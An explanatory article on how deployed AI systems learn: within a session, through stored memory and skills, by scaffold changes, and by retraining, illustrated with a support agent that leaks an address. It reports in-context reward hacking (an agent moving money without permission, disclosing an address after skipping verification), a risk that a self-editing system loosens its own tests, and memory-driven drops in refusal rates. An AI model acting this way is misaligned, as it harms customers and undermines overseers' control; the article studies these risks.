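# Where learning happens in AI systems: in a session, in stored memory, in the weights and in the developer's work

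## What it means for an AI system to learn, and where the change is kept

An AI system learns when something that has happened changes how it behaves later. Most AI systems in wide use are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. In such a system, the change can be kept in the text the model is working on, in notes outside the model, in the software around it, in the numbers that make up the model, or in the next model its developer trains. People call all of these "learning", although they differ in how long the change lasts, how many users it affects and who had a say in it.

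A phone company might use a language model with access to customer records as a support agent. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent could mistakenly read out the home address of a different customer with a similar name.

The customer can correct the agent, which then apologises and takes more care, but only for the rest of that chat. The agent can also save a note ("match the account number before giving out an address"), which the software loads into later chats. Staff at the phone company can write the same rule into the standing instructions that open every chat or, probably better, change the look-up tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's record. The firm that made the model can train it further on examples of such requests handled properly, or add the case to the training material and tests for its next model and release the improvement some months later.

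None of these gets the address back. Lonkar (2026) notes more generally, in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, that restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not undo actions it has already taken in the world.

### The parts of the system

A model is a neural network, made of simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, and training repeatedly adjusts them using examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. Pre-training comes first and takes the most computing power. During this stage, the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then refines the model's skills and behaviour. It includes fine-tuning on additional data and reinforcement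 learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers test checkpoints, release them and sometimes go back to them.

Deployment is the period in which the system does real work, for customers or inside the company that made it. The weights normally don't change during this period, but the context does. The context is everything the model can take into account at one time: the conversation so far, any documents or records the software has fetched, and the standing instructions at the top, called the system prompt. The agent that took more care after the customer objected did so because the objection was now in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

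Stored memory consists of notes, rules, past episodes or files of instructions kept outside the weights. A stored note affects the model only when a program finds it and puts it into the context. That program is the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), which also calls the model, gives it tools and manages its input. Bengio and colleagues separate the model from the system, which is one or more models combined with the other components that make them usable. The phone company's customers deal with a system, whose model may be the same one that thousands of other businesses rent.

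### A rule for change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that alter themselves through use, and they put the whole process into one line:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r) gives the agent's state after a task, θ′, from its state before the task, θ, the record of what it saw and did, τ, and the feedback, r. The state consists of the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order and arrangement of the steps), and f may change one or several of these. Over a series of tasks, the rule becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), so each update starts from the state the previous one produced.

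In the leaked-address case, τ is the transcript and r is the complaint. Saving a note changes only the memory, repairing the look-up tool changes the tools, and further training changes the model. The system prompt fits best with the workflow, though not neatly. Lonkar, who splits the state into six parts, gives prompts their own part and adds another for governance constraints such as permissions. The correction inside the chat changes none of the four parts, so θ′ = θ once the chat is over. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, use a nearly identical formula and likewise count an update only if its effect on behaviour persists.

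An agent can also learn the wrong thing from feedback. Shao and colleagues describe a service agent that offers refunds nobody asked for because its memory links refunds with happy customers. No attacker is involved, and f works as designed. Formally, the designer looks for the f that gives the highest total utility over all tasks, where utility is usually some measure of performance. If that measure counts satisfied customers but not leaked addresses, nothing in the rule discourages leaks.

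### Who chooses f, and who keeps the result

The formula has no symbol for whoever picks f. That may be an engineer who decides that the system will summarise every chat into a note, or a company that retrains on customer ratings each quarter. Gao and colleagues use this choice to test whether an agent is "self-evolving". They care less about the algorithm than about the "locus of autonomy", meaning whether the agent or its human engineers select the data and schedule the updates. They concede that self-evolution without human intervention is an aspiration, not the norm.

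Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose turning f itself into an agent, an "evolver" that diagnoses failures and decides what to change. Their example is an agent that computes statistics from a company's server logs and breaks when somebody renames a field. Retraining the model to fix one field name would be expensive and could damage other abilities. If the failure were saved as a note, the agent would have to work out the answer again each time. An evolver would write a small adapter for the new format, test it and keep it. The argument is convincing for a fault this local, but it depends on the evolver finding the right cause, and a privacy leak may have several causes.

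The second omission is the decision whether to keep the new state. As written, θ′ always replaces θ. In Lin and colleagues' version, the evolver first proposes a change, Δ. A gate, typically a set of automated tests or a human reviewer, then returns c = 1 to apply the change or c = 0 to keep the old state. The tests belong to the same store of material that the evolver may edit, so a system could in principle loosen the check that its own changes have to pass, a risk that deserves more concern than it receives in the paper.

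Lonkar's proposal deals with part of this. The process that generates changes has no control over the process that judges them, and it must freeze each proposed change before anyone draws the test cases. The change must then bring a worthwhile gain on at least one goal named in advance and lose no more than a set margin on any protected ability. It must also pass every mandatory check, including those on tool permissions and data access, however well it scores elsewhere. A new prompt that resolved more tickets but exposed addresses would be rejected, provided someone had made address exposure a mandatory check. Lonkar has tested the statistics only in a stylised simulation, not on a working agent.

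### Five questions for every level

Five questions apply to any correction, wherever it is kept: what signal triggers it, what does it change, who approves it, how many copies of the system does it reach, and how can it be undone? Rough answers for the leaked address follow.

| Where the correction goes | Signal | What it alters | Who approves | Reach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The customer objects | The context | Nobody else | One session | End the session |
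| A saved note | A complaint, or the agent's own review | Stored memory | Often nobody | Every session that loads the note | Delete the note |
| System prompt, scaffold or tools | Complaints, logs, failed tests | Instructions or code | The company running the agent, or an automated gate | Every session of that agent | Restore the previous version |
| Weights of the model in use | Feedback turned into training examples | The weights | The developer | Every copy with the new weights | Restore an earlier checkpoint |
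| The next model | Incident reports, test results | Training data, methods and tests, then new weights | The developer, at release | Everyone who moves to the new model | Return to the old model, if it is still on offer |

The row for saved notes covers the most variation. *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, says that a memory can belong to the agent as a whole, to one user or to one organisation, and that a single system can keep all three. So a note about addresses might protect one customer or all of them. The timing also varies, since an agent can write to its memory during a task, at the user's request or under its basic instructions, or a separate job can go through recent records afterwards and extract lessons. The second arrangement at least provides a natural point for someone to check the lessons.

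An operator can undo a change only if they know it happened. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues that self-modification is dangerous because, in conventional designs, an agent can alter its own rules or prompts without leaving a faithful record or any way to reverse the change. The paper proposes logging each such change as an event, so that an operator can replay a run as it stood before the change, or branch the run, apply the change in only one branch and compare the outcomes. The paper argues for this design but does not test it on a self-improving agent.

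The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares removing a harmful document that a system retrieves with removing a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights. Someone can delete the document, but nobody has a reliable method for removing only the pattern. A developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can quickly restore it, but this also removes everything else the model has gained since then.

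### Why "the model learned" is often false

LinkedIn's customer support agent got markedly better without any retraining of its underlying model. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, typically run once a week, for improving the agent's system prompt. A language model drafts several candidate prompts from the company's business rules. The pipeline scores each candidate on a set of test cases, combines and alters the best ones to make new candidates, and scores those too. Candidates that break a business rule get a score of zero or are removed. A winning prompt must pass regression checks before it is gradually rolled out to customers, and the system can return to the earlier version if something goes wrong.

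In a two-week trial with users assigned at random, the share of product and technical questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. The share of conversations sent to the correct human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%, based on a smaller set of 356 decisions in each arm. The trial tested evolved prompts, a new way of retrieving documents and the evaluation loop together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The agent that talked to customers was designed to carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. The learning took place in a pipeline that LinkedIn's engineers built and set limits on.

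*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls such a pipeline the Evolution Agent. It reads the records of earlier runs and edits the prompts, tool descriptions, tests and even permission rules that later agents work with. The improvements are made by an AI system, but not by the agent whose mistakes supplied the evidence.

A system described as self-improving may have changed less than the term suggests. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the system around an assistant that helps users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US research centre. When an answer fails, a diagnostic program checks whether the passages the assistant retrieved were enough to answer the question, and whether the information existed anywhere in the documentation. If it existed but was not retrieved, the fault lies with retrieval. If it did not exist, someone has to write it.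 Other faults go to the owners of the prompt, the model or the tools. Over 2,174 exchanges, this process cut the share of failures that the program could not assign to anyone from 41.4% to 14.2%. Human experts must approve every change that reaches users. When the paper appeared, the system had become better at diagnosing failures, but no approved correction had yet gone into the documentation that the live assistant searches.

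If this year's model leaks fewer addresses than last year's, it is usually because people and automated pipelines at the developer collected failures, trained new weights, tested them and chose to release them. Last year's weights are unchanged, so anyone still running them will see the model leak addresses as before.

### Does memory count as continual learning?

Writers who agree on all these facts still disagree about what "continual learning" means. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term for changes to the weights while the system serves users. By this definition, a chatbot that recalls a user's name by looking it up is not continually learning. Older research mostly fits this usage. Gao and colleagues explain that classical work on continual learning used memories chiefly as material for further training of the weights. LangChain uses the term more broadly, counting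 changes to the scaffold and stored context as well as to the weights. Lin and colleagues likewise define their "evolution" as continual learning during deployment and include changes to tools, code and memories.

The narrow definition reflects a real distinction, since a note is much easier to remove than a pattern in the weights. The Oxford post concludes from it that a safety test stays valid as long as the weights are frozen. This is true of the model but may not be true of the system, because memory alone can change behaviour substantially. Shao and colleagues found that one coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with no change to its weights. The wide definition is therefore safer for questions of oversight. From here on, "continual learning" means any lasting change to a deployed system, whether in its weights, memory, scaffold or tools.

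## Learning within one session, with the weights fixed

A language model computes each new token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, so the customer's objection changes the support agent's next reply even though the weights stay fixed. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, earlier text affects new tokens mainly through attention. At each position, an attention layer computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every earlier position. It then adds up the "values" from those positions, counting the best matches most. When the model writes its second reply, it draws on the earlier text in this way, including the words "that's not my address".

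Tool results reach the model in the same way. If the look-up tool returns two customers with similar names, the scaffold adds both records to the context, and the model's next tokens depend on them. Worked examples also reach the model this way. After reading ten complaints, each labelled with the department that handles it, a model can often label an eleventh.

### A case simple enough to calculate

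Training normally works by gradient descent, which measures a model's error on some examples and moves the weights a small step to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can give the same answer as a model that has just taken one such step, although the layer's own weights don't change.

Take a linear model, which predicts y as Wx, and N examples (x_i, y_i). Its squared error is

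L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wx_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If W starts at zero, the term Wx_i vanishes and the new weights are (η/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ. For a new input x, they predict

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x)

Linear attention, which omits the usual rescaling of match scores to add up to one, can compute the same sum. The new input x serves as the query, each x_i as a key and each y_i as a value, so x_i·x measures how well an example matches the query. The layer's fixed output matrix supplies η/N. (The original construction also has a minus sign, which the last step removes.) The layer makes the same prediction that an updated W would have made, although it contains no W.

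Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and η is 0.4. Then the prediction is (0.4/2) × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct if the rule is "double it". But 0.4 is the step size that fits these two examples. If η were 0.1, the prediction would be 1.5. If η were still 0.4 but the examples were (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the prediction would be 12.

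von Oswald and colleagues chose their step size to fit as well, by searching for the value that worked best over 10,000 practice problems. They then trained a single linear attention layer on random problems of this kind and compared it with one tuned step of gradient descent. The predictions were almost identical, and after a simple rescaling the trained weights matched the hand-built ones. This is good evidence about small models trained on nothing but regression. The researchers themselves expected it to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

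### What real language models do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that a transformer's ability to imitate gradient descent, given suitable weights, is little evidence that a model trained on ordinary text does so. At the size of LLaMa-7B, an open model from Meta, the hand-built layer would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Shuffling the examples also doesn't change a gradient step, which averages over them, but LLaMa-7B's output probabilities shifted when it received the same eight examples in different orders. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

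A later result is more general, and easier to over-read. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can rewrite the effect of context on a transformer block as a change of weights. Let a be the attention layer's output without the context, a′ its output with the context, and W the weight matrix that comes next. Define

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the altered weights without the context give the same result as the original weights with it. The computer never calculates ΔW, and ΔW differs from one query token to the next. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the link to gradient descent is partly a matter of notation, since any series of additions to W can be written that way. They tested the idea on models that learn linear functions, and a follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025),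 leaves models trained on language to future work. The theorem does show that behaviour can change substantially while the weights stay fixed.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model responsible for in-context learning. An attention layer contains several "heads" that do their matching in parallel. Earlier work attributed in-context learning to induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights and measured how well each model still picked up a task from ten examples. Disabling "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, did the most harm. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads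 did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. *When Context Sticks* (2026) lists another account alongside these, which treats in-context learning as a kind of Bayesian inference in which the model infers the task from the examples.

The gradient-descent account still has some support. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) let models take actual gradient steps on the document they were reading. Two Qwen models that include linear-attention layers improved by less than 1% on the rest of the document, and Saka infers that those layers already adapt to it. This is plausible, but the small gain could have other causes.

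A model can sometimes apply a fact more flexibly when the fact is in its context than after training on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences that each named a fictional celebrity and then described that person. Given only the description, the model almost never picked the right name after fine-tuning on the sentences, but was nearly perfect with them in its context. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models on artificial languages. Fine-tuning was generally better than in-context learning at distinguishing valid new strings from invalid ones in the training language, but no better on related languages. So a stated correction may carry over to new cases better while it stays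 in the context than the same sentence would after fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether a model with fixed weights could keep learning this way indefinitely.

### Checking an answer without help

The simplest way to correct a model is to ask it to review its answer, but early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

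Earlier papers had reported gains, but their experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. They also pointed out that the extra computing needed for reviewing could be used in other ways. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated the maths problems, with nine responses per question, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

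Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, puts the trade-off into a formula. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH

Llama-3.1-70B, another open model from Meta, got 89.3% of a set of yes/no reading questions right at first. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 5.4% of the right ones. Accuracy still fell by about one point, because the corrected answers made up 3.7% of all questions and the spoiled ones 4.8%. Across 29 open models and three tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The largest gain on the maths test, 25.5 points, went to a smaller Llama model that had started at 17.4% and so had few right answers to lose. Prompts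 and length limits varied between models, so these figures are a poor guide to which model revises best.

By this formula, revision is less likely to help with safety, where the starting rate of good behaviour is usually high. If an agent mishandles one address request in a hundred, telling it to reconsider every response would reduce its errors only if R were more than 99 times H. An operator who minds a leak much more than a needless refusal could accept a lower ratio, but would first have to know which kind of error the revisions produce.

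Self-review works much better when the model can check its answer against something definite. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. On a logic puzzle where a set of true/false values that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the models also gained on average, but in the worst case revision turned 13% of all answers from right to wrong. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right move, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower than before. Checking whether an account number matches resembles the logic puzzle, while judging whether a reply could hurt someone is closer to Codenames. Stav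 and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so their results don't show that revision is the better use of it.

### Corrections from outside

Models do far better when told what is wrong with their answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including maths questions and law essays, with five attempts at each. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met them all.

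| Model | First attempt | Fifth attempt, no feedback | Fifth attempt, told which items it had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The last column overstates how well the models would do with most customers' feedback, because the feedback came from the grader's own checklist, and few customers can supply anything so exact. In a more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues showed Gemini the full checklist but gave no advice on how to meet it, and the score reached 75.8% by the fifth attempt. Gemini's main difficulty was therefore finding out what needed fixing, since it could make most of the fixes itself.

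Models sometimes fail to correct their errors even when the feedback is accurate. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired each model with a second one that had the correct answer and explained the error without revealing the answer. After up to ten attempts at competition maths problems, the best models were still 15–25% short of the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often stuck to one or two wrong options through several rounds of correction. The paper ruled out the obvious explanations, such as overconfidence, and found that models mostly failed because they did not take up clear and accurate feedback. The strongest model tested was Claude 3.7, from early 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. An apology from the support agent is therefore weak evidence that it has corrected its behaviour,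 and someone has to check how it handles the next address request.

### When feedback leads to a harmful shortcut

The same responsiveness can make a fixed model behave worse during a session. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens through reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for feedback without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Reward hacking is usually discussed as a fault of training, but here it happens entirely in the context. The model acts, receives the result as text, and takes that text into account in its next action.

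Pan and colleagues distinguished two ways that feedback can lead a model to cause harm while pursuing its goal. In the first, the model keeps improving an output. An agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter can read its earlier posts and rewrite them to be more provocative, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In the second, the model changes its plan. If an agent tries to pay a bill and gets an error about insufficient funds, it may move money from another account without permission. In both cases the stated goal leaves out something that the person who set it took for granted, and each round of feedback gives the model another chance to exploit the omission.

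Within a few steps, the phone company's agent could disclose an address to a customer who has not given an account number. Its instructions are to resolve queries without involving staff. It looks up a parcel, and the tool returns an error because the account number is missing. It then searches by surname, which works, and reads out the address on the first record. Each step is a competent response to the previous result. If the customer is satisfied, the log records the query as resolved.

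The feedback experiments give some reason to expect this from newer models too. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist, models dealt with the items they had seen and struggled with the rest. This suggests that feedback covering speed and customer satisfaction but not privacy will improve only speed and satisfaction, though that is an inference, because the experiment didn't measure harm. It also suggests that a model that uses feedback better will be better at finding shortcuts, unless the feedback mentions the harm they cause.

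Pan and colleagues concluded that testing with a fixed set of questions misses the problem, because the harmful behaviour appears only after the model's own actions have changed what it sees. A developer could run the model on thousands of single requests, find nothing wrong, and release a model that misbehaves on the sixth step of a task.

### How a correction gets lost

A correction given in the context affects only that session. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents four times on each of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Agents that kept nothing between attempts did no better on the later attempts than on the first, although they could search all the bank's policy documents. *Learning on the Job* tested saving lessons for later sessions as a remedy.

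Later text can weaken a correction made earlier in the same session. In the arithmetic above, adding a third example, (2, 0), to (1, 2) and (2, 4) lowers the prediction for 3 from 6 to 4, although the first two examples are still there. Real models don't follow that formula, but Lampinen and colleagues did see interference between facts as the context grew, and cut their largest sets of documents to an eighth before putting them in. The later text may also be wrong. A customer who insists that the account check is unnecessary supplies the same kind of input as one who reports a leak. Zhang found that prompts pressing a model harder to switch its answer changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

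A rule can also be lost when a session runs long. A context has a maximum length, and as a session approaches it, many scaffolds have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. According to Tablan and colleagues, Zahn and Chana found that compaction lost 60% of the facts held in the context and silently dropped behavioural constraints.

Losing a prohibition is more worrying for safety than losing a fact. If a fact goes missing, the agent may have to ask for it again, and somebody notices, but a missing prohibition produces no error. A summary can also easily omit a prohibition, since a rule about addresses looks irrelevant during an hour spent on a billing dispute. The agent is then in the same position as one that never received the rule. An engineer who reads the full log will see the rule near the top and may assume that it still applied.

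Operators can reduce this risk by keeping important rules out of the part that gets summarised. For example, the scaffold can reinsert the system prompt word for word after each compaction. A look-up tool that returns only the logged-in customer's record is safer still, because that limit is in the tool's code, where summarising can't remove it.

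## Learning through stored memory, skills and tools

A correction outlasts its session only if the agent or its scaffold saves it outside the context. They may save a record of what happened, a fact or a procedure. Developers call a stored procedure a skill, and it can be written instructions or code. An agent can also write a small program and keep it as a new tool for later tasks.

### From a mistake to a stored lesson

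Suppose the phone company's agent has read out the wrong customer's address and the chat has ended. To learn from this, the agent needs feedback, such as a complaint, a rating or a correction from staff. The cycle can fail at this step, because a caller who didn't notice the mistake may give the chat five stars.

Next, a language model, often the one that made the mistake, turns the transcript and the feedback into a lesson. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, built a writing agent that does this. If such an agent were told that its second paragraph lacked "synesthetic language", it would store a general principle about blending the senses. A lesson has to be broader than the incident behind it or it will rarely apply again, but the model has to guess how much broader. After the leak, it could write "match the account number before giving out an address", which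 is right. It could also write "never give out addresses", which would stop it from answering ordinary parcel queries, or "ask customers to spell their surname", which would not have prevented the leak.

The system then stores the lesson and may merge it with similar ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a general framework for agent memory, cites evidence that when a language model repeatedly rewrites a memory, the memory becomes more useful at first and then less useful. Summaries tend to omit the circumstances in which a lesson held, and the system can turn a single lucky success into a lasting rule.

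In a later chat, the agent has to find the stored lesson. Gallego's agent reads a list of file names and opens those that look relevant, while many other systems rank entries by their similarity to the request. An intact lesson may never be retrieved because other entries rank higher. The model can also retrieve a lesson but not follow it. If the search finds the address rule in 80% of the chats that need it, and the model follows it in 70% of those, the rule works in only 56% of the chats that need it.

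The memory also needs maintenance. If the phone company replaces account numbers with passcodes, the note about account numbers becomes wrong, and somebody has to revise or delete it. Deleting it may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it to write a summary or a skill that still contains the old rule. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on how to repair summaries and skills derived from a bad entry.

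### A test at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues tested the whole cycle on their 97 customer-service tasks, with four attempts at each. A second language model plays a bank customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

The experiment compared pass/fail feedback, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, with full corrections, where it also received the right sequence of actions after a failure. After a conversation, the agent wrote a lesson in the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". If it had failed and didn't know the right answer, it could record only what to avoid. If it had the answer, a program rejected the lesson until it contained the decisive details word for word. Attempts to save anything during a conversation had no effect, so the agent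 couldn't store a confident mistake before the outcome was known.

| Model and condition | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, pass/fail feedback | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, full corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, reading Claude's memory | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
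| Claude Sonnet 5, full corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's memory | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

Pass/fail feedback raised the score of Mistral Large, an open model, to 1.6 times its baseline, and full corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Claude Sonnet 5 had a much higher baseline and still gained 15 percentage points from corrections. Tablan and colleagues did not test it with pass/fail feedback, to save money. The improvement came between attempts, as expected if memory is responsible. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, and Claude went from 26 to 48.

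The same figures are less impressive as a measure of how well the agent corrects mistakes. Although it received the verified solution after each failure, Mistral failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its last attempt and Claude failed 49. What Mistral learned from corrections was also less stable. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% with pass/fail feedback, although the pass/fail agent was mostly repeating tasks it could already do.

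Each model's notes also helped the other model, and this was true even of the weaker model's notes. Tablan and colleagues froze the notes that each model had written from corrections and let the other read them. Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own, partly because it had the complete set from its first attempt. But its success rate with Claude's notes, 28.9%, was still higher than the 23.7% it had reached by its fourth attempt with its own. With the other's notes, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts at tasks that it had never solved alone but the other had solved while building those notes. Claude had only seven such tasks, so its figure is rough.

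The study's main limit is that it retested each lesson on the task it came from, so the memory might have worked as a list of answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, that the rules describe situations, and that another model could use them. The last argument is weak because the other model was tested on the same 97 tasks. The results also suggest that the lessons did not help with new tasks. All first attempts came before any second attempts, so the later tasks began with lessons from earlier ones already in memory, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule.

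The feedback was also perfect, unlike customers' ratings, and each condition ran only once. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They did release their data and code, and their comparison with an agent that searches the policy documents is fair. The study is good evidence that an agent can learn from corrections when the same problem comes back, but it doesn't yet show that the agent gets better at the job.

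### Learning that carries over to new problems

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which earlier problems contain clues to later ones. In one of them, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries, so it helps to remember what the tables contain. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The other tasks cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasting and poker.

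A strong model may score well here without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, with and without its accumulated experience, and calculated the gain as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The best system gained 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory, just the full record of earlier problems left in its context. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, it gained 18.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context, at a cost of about $18 per run. With ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, it gained 8.6% at about $63 per run.

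Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory, because Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves individual memories, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, the same as plain context. The benchmark also favours plain context, since its sequences contain only tens of problems. A support agent that handles thousands of chats a week could not keep them all in context. The failures are more informative than the ranking. Agents kept early, wrong beliefs after feedback had contradicted them, and memory systems added false generalisations. On the disease task no system learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them all.

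This is still hard for newer models. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five linked assignments, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. The best of 17 systems, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Diagnostic feedback and one chance to revise raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain is weak evidence about memory because it includes the benefit of trying the same assignment again. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, experience with basic tasks helped agents with harder ones, but additional experience did not reliably improve their results further.

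One reason is that agents apply lessons to tasks they don't fit. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, had an agent repair programs from nine families of bugs and write down what it learned. An agent that never updated its instructions averaged 0.775 on hidden tests. Adding a rule learned from one family to the instructions for every family lowered the average to 0.713, while adding it only to the instructions for the family it came from raised the average to 0.816. Both comparisons used the same rule and the same repaired programs, so the difference came entirely from where the agent used the rule. In 27 further runs with the bug families in random order, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than a shared one and 0.055 higher than no learning.

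Cheng and colleagues also tested each lesson before storing it. The agent attempted the same set of repairs with the old and the new instructions, and kept the new ones only if they helped on the current family and caused no more than a tiny loss on earlier ones. They give a condition for when such a check does more good than harm. Let π be the share of proposed lessons that are beneficial, G their average gain and L the average loss from the others. If the check accepts a share α of the good lessons and β of the bad ones, the agent improves on average when

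παG > (1 − π)βL

Suppose half the proposed lessons are good, and the check accepts 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If a bad lesson hurts as much as a good one helps, the accepted lessons do six times as much good as harm. If a bad lesson hurts ten times as much as a good one helps, as a lesson that leaks addresses might, the agent gets worse overall. Adding tests helps only if they catch bad lessons that the existing tests miss.

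In code repair, running the program shows whether a lesson works, and the benchmark labels each task with its family. A support agent has no such test or labels. Somebody would have to decide whether a request belongs under "addresses" or "billing", and it may well involve both.

### Harmless memories and weaker refusals

A correct and useful lesson can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues studied how changes to an agent's memory, tools, workflow or weights through ordinary use affect its safety, and called the harmful changes "misevolution".

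The researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then gave it these strategies, with no harmful material added, along with requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

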